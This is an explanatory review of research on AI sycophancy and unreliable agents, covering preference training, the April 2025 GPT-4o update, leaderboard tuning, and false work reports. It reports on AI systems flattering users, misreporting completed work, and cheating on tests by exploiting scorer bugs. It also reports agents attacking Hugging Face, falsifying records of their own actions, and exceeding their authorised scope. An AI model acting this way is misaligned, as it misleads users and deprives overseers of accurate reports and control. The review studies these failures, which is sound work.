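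The study also counted subtler faults, including paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. A seller palters by praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. In the shopping conversations, paltering rose by 57.8 points after training and unsupported claims by 55.6. Paltering also did more harm after training. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product that lacked the wanted feature, to 1, for the cheapest one that had it. Paltering lowered this score by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, more than any other fault they measured.

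These counts are less reliable than the table because a language model did the labelling, and people labelling the same kinds of fault agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance. The language model matched the majority human label in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed.

The habit partly carried over to other subjects. In 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, the four faults became more common by about 8 to 10 points, a small fraction of the increase seen in shopping scenarios. *RLHS* reports that the models trained on shopping conversations also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, which is unrelated to shopping. The formulas leave out this kind of spillover between subjects.

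The shopping experiment covers the simplest case, in which the only training goal is the user's satisfaction at the end of a conversation and the user can't check the answer. A commercial developer would normally add other rewards and train on many subjects at once.

### Training for a warm style

Developers can also make an assistant more likeable by training it to imitate a friendly style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects the content of the assistant's replies as well as their tone. They had a language model rewrite chatbot replies from real conversations with people in a warmer tone, then fine-tuned five models on the result. The training used no raters, user feedback or reward. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one and GPT-4o.

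The researchers instructed the rewriting model to keep all facts and technical details unchanged while adding empathy, reassurance and an informal tone, and validating the user's feelings. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces the instructions. The dataset was small, with 3,667 pairs of messages from 1,617 conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

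The warmer models nevertheless made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on a test of disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase on these plain questions was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

People who want comfort rarely ask plain questions, so Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. The researchers also tested questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points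 higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

Almost any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth was responsible for the extra errors. Their best evidence comes from a control. They rewrote the same replies in a cold style, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on those. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but after correcting for length, their error rates were still 7.0 points higher. On standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

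The most likely explanation is that, in the text language models learn from, people who write warmly also tend to soften bad news and avoid contradicting each other, so training a model to be warm may strengthen those habits too. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, since warm and cold replies may differ in other ways. The instruction to validate feelings may contribute, because a model could easily extend it to beliefs.

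Training a model for a warm tone may also change its verdicts, so it could do harm even though tone made no difference to how far a verdict swayed people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests, so a developer could miss the change unless the tests included sad users and users with mistaken beliefs.

Preference training could produce the same effect indirectly if raters or users reward warmth, as Meta's experiment with hearts suggests they do. However, Ibrahim and colleagues trained only for warmth, while commercial developers usually reward correctness too. It is still unknown how much accuracy an assistant would lose if trained for both.

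## Deployed chat assistants tuned on user approval

Commercial developers train for friendliness, correctness and other qualities at once, and they can get the balance wrong. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and no laboratory study can match that scale or the commercial setting. The episode is much weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

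### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that the behaviour was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

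On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account of how it builds such updates. It tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them into one model. This time the adjustments included better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. As part of the feedback work, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

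OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift worse. It also said that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. An earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The two posts don't quite agree on how new the thumbs data was, since the shorter one describes it as a normal part of training and the longer one as an additional signal in this update.

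OpenAI could establish the dates, the changes that went into the model, the test results and the decision to launch from its own records, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is a hypothesis. To test it, the company would have to retrain the model with individual changes removed, such as the thumbs reward or the memory changes, and neither post reports such an experiment. The hypothesis is plausible because Williams and colleagues produced much worse behaviour by training on simulated thumbs ratings alone.

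Testing each change to the rewards separately gives little assurance about the combination, because changes that pass individually can fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old mixture of rewards scores a correction 0.6 higher than an answer endorsing the user's false belief, and that each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.25. Corrections still lead by 0.35 after one change, but endorsement leads by 0.15 after all three. If the starting model endorses the belief 30% of the time and k is 10, the trained assistant endorses it 0.1% of the time under the old rewards, 1.3% with one change and 66% with all three.

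### How the update passed its tests

Before the launch, OpenAI ran a controlled A/B test in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one. The test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures suggested that people liked the update, but they could not establish whether the new model's answers were truthful.

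OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of prompts before release, also looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of its release process.

The only warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good metrics and launched the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

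Testers must often dislike something about a new version, and a company that held back every update for that reason would release very few. Still, most of the favourable evidence from real users showed only their approval, so more of it could not have answered the testers' concern, and someone needed to find out what felt off.

OpenAI then changed its safety review to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. Previously, the company had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination and deception to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

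Neither post included a promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI said it would revise how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret an answer they liked at first, but not when they never find out that the answer was wrong.

### Users who disliked the flattery and users who missed the warmth

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how some users discussed sycophancy they had noticed on their own. They recognised it from superlative praise and from complete reversals when they framed a question differently. Some put the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticised work that ChatGPT had praised, and some pretended to be a second person to see whether the verdict changed. Several came away frustrated and distrustful. Because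 these users had thought about the issue enough to discuss it, their accounts don't show how many others took the praise at face value.

Many other users protested that they had lost something like a companion when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. Many of those who protested found GPT-4o warmer than GPT-5, though the version they wanted back was not the April update, which had been gone for months.

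The protest is good evidence of what those users preferred. On its own, it is little evidence of whether the model was good for them, because some may have got real comfort or better writing help from it. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give stronger evidence that people can prefer answers that don't benefit them, since participants gave higher ratings to the answers that made them less willing to repair a quarrel. The protest also shows that loyal customers may complain when a developer makes an assistant less agreeable, whereas nobody will complain on behalf of people who never got an apology because the assistant was too agreeable.

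### Developers' measurements since the update

GPT-5 was less sycophantic in live use, at least by OpenAI's measure. In preliminary A/B tests, sycophancy became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, according to *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. Unlike the April test, these tests measured sycophancy as well as approval. The percentages are relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy was to begin with.

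Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Techzine (2025) reported that neither company found serious misalignment, but that Claude models too were regularly sycophantic, sometimes to the point of confirming delusions. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 in automated audits of sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Its charts compare the models' relative performance but don't show how often users would encounter the behaviour.

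In a harder test, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue real conversations that had already gone wrong under earlier models, as if it had written the previous replies itself. It changed course appropriately in only 10% of them, so a model that rarely starts flattering users may still continue flattery that has already begun.

The most informative measurement from a developer, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covers ordinary use. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those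 about spirituality.

Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total but, by this count, about a third of the sycophantic ones. In the sycophantic ones, Claude typically agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, or helped someone read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Users objected to Claude's answers more often in relationship conversations than in other domains (21% of conversations, against an average of 15%). Across all domains, sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%).

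Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training. The model gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. In a stress test on real conversations that had gone wrong, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships, and also improved in other domains. The test conversations came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the chat with Anthropic. Researchers used this feedback to find conversations worth examining, but judged the answers by a separate standard.

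The company says it can't tell how much the new data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models and it had no version trained the same way without that data. The grader was itself a Claude model, and people checked only a small subset of its decisions. Transcripts also can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the user would have asked instead.

A randomised trial can better test whether sycophancy causes harm. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits the transcripts of a deployed agent that helps people reflect, and measures both whether the agent was sycophantic and whether this harmed the outcomes it was meant to improve. According to the paper, nobody had previously measured both in the field. Random assignment matters because people who receive a lot of flattery may already differ from other users. Someone in a bitter dispute, for instance,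 may both demand more agreement and fare worse afterwards whatever the assistant tells them.

### How current models hold up when users persist

Independent researchers have found much higher rates of failure when users keep arguing. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is wrong, never gives way and makes a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions that contain a false assumption and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. They counted a collapse only when the assistant asserted the false claim or stereotype in its own voice, without conditions. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

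| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Some failures on false assumptions came from ignorance, since the models got 2 to 8% of those questions wrong before anyone had argued with them. In the rest, the models stated the correct position and later gave it up. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and held to this for several turns, but agreed with the user at turn 12. In its written reasoning, it had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a corrective note, which it left out of the reply.

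In the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in that reasoning in 50 to 89% of the collapses they analysed. This is worse for trustworthiness than ignorance, because more knowledge would not have fixed the answer. Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with weakening, which happened in 44.3% of the turns that used one.

These figures don't estimate everyday behaviour, because few people argue about traffic lights for 25 turns and most would presumably accept a good explanation at some point. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge and may have favoured itself, though it agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of 100 turns. Tang and colleagues also tested three versions of a small open model, Olmo 3, to learn what post-training contributes. The untuned version collapsed less often on stereotypes than the two post-trained ones (8% against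 44% and 62%), but its replies were so repetitive that they barely responded to the conversation. The comparison therefore can't show that post-training caused the weakness.

### The newest models and the trouble with comparing them

Anthropic's automated audit provides the latest sycophancy figure for Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, with about 4,000 investigations for each. The difference is small, and the means were published without confidence bounds, so it's hard to say how much of it is real. The audit defines sycophancy as excessive unprompted praise, agreement or contrition, so a low score does not mean that the model would hold out against a user who argues for 25 turns.

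OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations designed to bring out emotional reliance. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and it repeated the error significantly less often. Both tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so their error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use.

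Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also tried to estimate how it would behave in ordinary use. It took a broadly representative set of recent conversations with names and other identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. This method might have caught the April 2025 problem before it reached millions of people, if sycophancy had been one of the labels. It can't show how users would have responded to the new replies, and what people ask changes over time.

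"Sycophancy rate" can evidently refer to different things, and tests can give the same model very different scores. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash reversed its stance on 5.3% of topics, the lowest rate of 17 models. In another test listed by Wizwand, its sycophancy rate was 68%, the highest of ten. GPT-5.2 also had a higher rate than the older GPT-4o in that test (53% against 34%), while Opus 4.6 scored 2%.

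*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave four assistants the same 1,000 prompts through their chat apps and through the API, the channel that software developers use. Most outside audits use the API, where the company's system prompt and the assistant's memory of the user are normally absent, so they may not measure the product that the public uses. The study also distinguishes favouritism from poor judgement by presenting matched versions of a conflict from opposing sides. If an assistant absolves whoever is speaking in both versions, the favouritism is evident without a grader.

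The safest comparisons are between models given the same test under the same conditions. In such comparisons, Anthropic's models have improved over several generations on Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on its predecessor in live use. The improvements are probably real, but the companies chose both the training and the tests. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an outside experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, still found flattery and excessive agreement on average across its 30 tasks. This result and the collapses under sustained argument suggest that developers have made sycophancy less common but have not eliminated it.

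### Leaderboards built on preference

Developers also compete for approval in public. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors vote between anonymous models. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. A high ranking brings press coverage and customers, so developers have good reason to tune their models for these voters.

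In April 2025 Meta caused a scandal by announcing that Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on a leaderboard based on user votes, when the version ranked there was an experimental one optimised for conversation. The public version ranked far lower once the site tested it, so people who chose the model for its ranking would have received a different one. The gap suggests that tuning for conversation can gain a model many votes, though outsiders don't know everything that differed between the two versions.

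Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. Using data on about two million votes, it found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4, while Google had tested 10. Neither company had to publish the scores of the variants it dropped. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. Every score contains some luck, so the best of several scores is, on average, higher than that model's true score.

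To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome and inside knowledge of how the site treated smaller competitors.

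Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, and that the paper's simulated gain of about 100 points depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many models as the site had room for. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's initial response, which he thought avoided the central issue of developers picking their best result and hiding the others.

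Arena has the stronger argument about luck, because a lucky score falls back when enough new people vote. Overlapping intervals don't refute the complaint, though, since selection exploits this kind of noise. The paper is inconsistent about the simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

More voting can't remove an advantage that comes from pleasing voters. If one of 27 variants leads because it is chattier, it will keep its lead for as long as voters like chattiness. Arena replied that any substantial gain must come from real improvements to the model, but that is true only if whatever wins votes counts as an improvement. Arena's visitors have no more reason than paid raters to check a confident claim before they vote.

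Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data. Raising the data's share of a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the style of the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The gain is still what one would expect if the model had learned what a particular audience asks and likes.

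The operators said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. They also said they would label retired models clearly. By September 2025, the site, then called LMArena, had begun to log changes to its methods and had a policy of listing only generally available models, which directly addresses the Maverick problem.

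The site had already introduced a correction called style control in 2024. It adds features of the two answers, such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, to the formula that predicts votes:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_j \gamma_j d_j\Big)$$

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, d_j is the difference between the two answers on feature j, and γ_j is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. This correction lowers the score of a model that wins mainly because it writes long, heavily formatted answers. Like other corrections for length and formatting, it doesn't account for answers that agree with a voter's mistake, and it can take credit away from an answer that was longer because the question needed it.

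*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* found that models with higher Arena scores reversed their stance less often, and the correlation was strong. Popular models are therefore not necessarily less trustworthy overall. The correlation is probably because the 17 models ranged from small open ones to leading commercial ones, and better models tend to do well on both measures. The leaderboard can therefore help someone choose between a weak model and a strong one, but it is a poor guide to choosing between two versions of the same model when the developer has tuned one for votes.

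## Deployed agents working without supervision

Visitors to Arena read two answers before voting, but a developer who leaves an agent running overnight may read only its closing message, after it has already edited files or sent emails. Work that nobody checks has to meet a higher standard. A draft letter that is usually right and easy to check is useful to a tenant who reads it before sending it. An agent that sends the letter itself has to get the notice period right, or recognise that it is unsure and stop.

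### How errors add up

Agents take many steps, so even a low error rate can ruin a long job. Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the job. A reader who catches and fixes a share c of the mistakes leaves an error rate of e(1 − c) per step. The chance that the whole job comes out right is then

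$$P = \big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^n$$

The table gives the results for an agent that gets 95% of its steps right.

| Reader | Uncorrected errors per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Fixes 80% of errors | 1% | 82% | 61% |
| Fixes 40% of errors | 3% | 54% | 22% |

Having a reader fix 80% of an agent's errors helps as much as cutting the agent's error rate to a fifth. If the agent makes an error on 5% of steps, its success rate over 20 steps with this reader is 82%. If training then makes the mistakes look more polished and the reader fixes only 40% of them, success falls to 54%, although the agent makes no more mistakes than before. The drop in errors caught was smaller in Wen and colleagues' study, where programming students went from catching about 70% of wrong programs to 52%. At those rates, success over 20 steps would fall from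 74% to 62%, assuming the reader fixes everything they catch.

An update can also help an unattended agent while making supervised work worse. Suppose training cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 3% but makes the remaining errors more plausible, so the reader catches only 40% of them instead of 80%. On a 20-step task, the agent's chance of success rises from 36% to 54% when it works alone but falls from 82% to 70% when the reader checks its work.

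Real steps are not independent. An agent can run its code, see it crash and fix the mistake, which leaves fewer errors for a reader to catch. Errors also cluster. If all of an agent's mistakes fell in one job out of twenty, 95% of its jobs would be free of errors with the same average accuracy per step. The calculation therefore illustrates why readers matter but doesn't estimate how often any real agent succeeds.

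A person who hasn't watched the steps can still check the work at the end. They usually start from the agent's account of what it did, so a false account can remove their last chance to catch a mistake.

### False reports of finished work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measures how often agents give false accounts of their work. The researchers asked twelve models to review collections of files, in jobs such as checking mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. Each collection was small enough for the models to take in at once, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. The researchers then compared this explanation with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

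By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. It disclosed the gap in about a fifth. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading, through either a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

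The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of them, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 77%. A report that admits a gap can still be safer to rely on than a false claim of a complete review, because its readers know to look further.

Requiring agents to hand parts of the job to subagents (further copies of a model that each work on one part) led them to open more files. It didn't make the incomplete reviews more honest, and 83 to 100% were still misleading, depending on the model.

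These rates are for long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They mostly used Claude Opus to try out their designs, which may have biased the comparison between companies.

False reports are less common in ordinary programming, but still frequent. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support.

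Many of the false claims came alongside real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for never arrived. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one. A hurried user could take the passing tests or the healthy service as proof that the task was done.

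When users challenged a false claim and the agent admitted it, fixing the problem took a median of three more user messages and under six minutes of recorded agent time. It took so little effort because someone had noticed the mistake. In unattended use, the next person or agent would build on it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when the developer objected to something the agent had done. It found 16,118, of which 22.6% involved misreported work and 38.3% involved breaking an explicit instruction. About nine in ten of these problems made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but caused no irreversible damage. The overall rate of problems fell over time, while the shares of misreporting and broken instructions grew. This could simply mean that agents improved faster at other things. The method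 also misses false reports that the developer believed, which matter most for unattended use.

Agents may make fewer false reports when the listener can check them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they announced success in 45% and 47% of cases respectively, for example by confirming a refund that the database didn't contain. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. However, telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, and telecom was the only domain in the study where the customer could check.

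### Using another model as the reader

If people don't have time to read an agent's work, a company might ask another language model to do it. This works badly when the model relies on how the work sounds. Advani gave five models records of conversations and asked whether the agent had completed its task. He measured how often each model would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 50%. None of the models scored above 65%. Confident closing words misled them, much as an assertive tone misled Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 83% on tasks it had not seen.

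A newer model with a more specific task did much better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra split each report into claims and compare them with the agent's records, using a list of common types of false claim. It found 87% of the false claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. The same model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

Automated readers can therefore do some of the checking that people no longer do, but they may still miss the claim that matters. The method also needs an accurate record of what the agent did, and some agents have tampered with their records.

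### Agents that work towards the score

An agent can mislead both people and automatic checks. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using disallowed strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

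| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A customer who checks only whether the tests pass is in effect counting cheating as success. The estimate is less than a twentieth as long if cheating counts as failure, as it would for a customer who needs working software. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of ability. It had detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it noted that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

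METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents itself. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR would worry that it had only learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack grew out of attempts to trick the test's automatic scorer, and its main aim seemed to be to find out how the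 scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

Many of the agents had tasks that, by accident, were impossible to complete honestly. An agent that stayed within its authority would have reported this and stopped. Instead, about 700 agents took part in the attack, some after noting in their written reasoning that it went beyond their task. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. This falsification weakens any safeguard that relies on reading the record afterwards.

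These agents were in a test that included impossible tasks, which gave them an unusual reason to look for another way to pass. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often an agent would do something similar in an ordinary office, but it does show that an unattended agent can do serious harm even when it has no user to please.

### Persistence and authority

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. These details come from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The Free Press Journal's *'More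 Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved in another way, becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which means stopping before the task is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A broken link and a missing password can both stop an agent from finishing a task, but the password may have been withheld to keep the agent out, so an agent that learns to get past obstacles also has to learn which ones to leave alone.

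Tests of whether agents stay within their authority also give conflicting results. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute found the reverse in simulated cybersecurity work. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Customers still can't assume that better scores in one setting will carry over to another.

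### Long tasks with and without help

Agents already do a lot of useful work with little supervision. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. A company would be unlikely to end these office hours if the agents' help usually failed. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

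eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks, so the share of all attempted tasks that agents finished without help was even smaller. If they succeeded on 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 40% on their own. However, some interventions may have been only brief clarifications that the agents could have managed without. And if nearly half of the successes needed no help, agents completed many jobs of several hours unaided.

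Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left agents alone for longer. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper good enough for the conference, with six days, a computer and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who had originally studied the question then reviewed the agent's paper.

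The agents did all the engineering without human help, which is impressive for a job of this length. But the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as those on paper length.

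The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept. These AI reviewers raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents needed to start again with a better experiment, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. A supervisor who read one of the early reviews could have told them to start again while they still had days left.

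Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were not close to acceptance, and nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. For now, the evidence supports letting an agent do the engineering unsupervised more than it supports letting one decide what the results mean.

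Agents also complete most tasks in some narrower settings. In Advani's customer service data, 82% of conversations ended with the database in the right state, and about 6% of all conversations included a false claim of success. Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. A shop can probably tolerate an occasional missing refund if it reconciles its accounts every night, but a hospital could not accept a similar error rate in prescriptions.

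### How much preference training explains

The false completion reports look like what we would expect from training on approval. A rater who sees only the final message can't tell a complete review from one that merely claims to be complete, and may well prefer either to a report that admits a gap. Lang and colleagues describe this situation in their example of hidden error messages. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such training may teach agents to overclaim, but did not test this.

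Preference training is a poor explanation for agents that attack the program scoring their work. Developers also train agents on task success, which a program often measures, and this training could teach agents to cheat when the test has flaws. These failures therefore aren't simply evidence against human feedback, and replacing human raters with automatic checks wouldn't by itself make an agent safe to leave unsupervised. Experiments that deliberately induce reward hacking can examine the link between training on task success and cheating more directly than observations of commercial agents can.

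A check on the finished work may also exclude the agent's report about it. If a coding agent's reward depends only on whether its program passes the tests, a false sentence in the closing message does not lower the reward. The agent then has no direct incentive to mislead the user, but no incentive to be accurate either.

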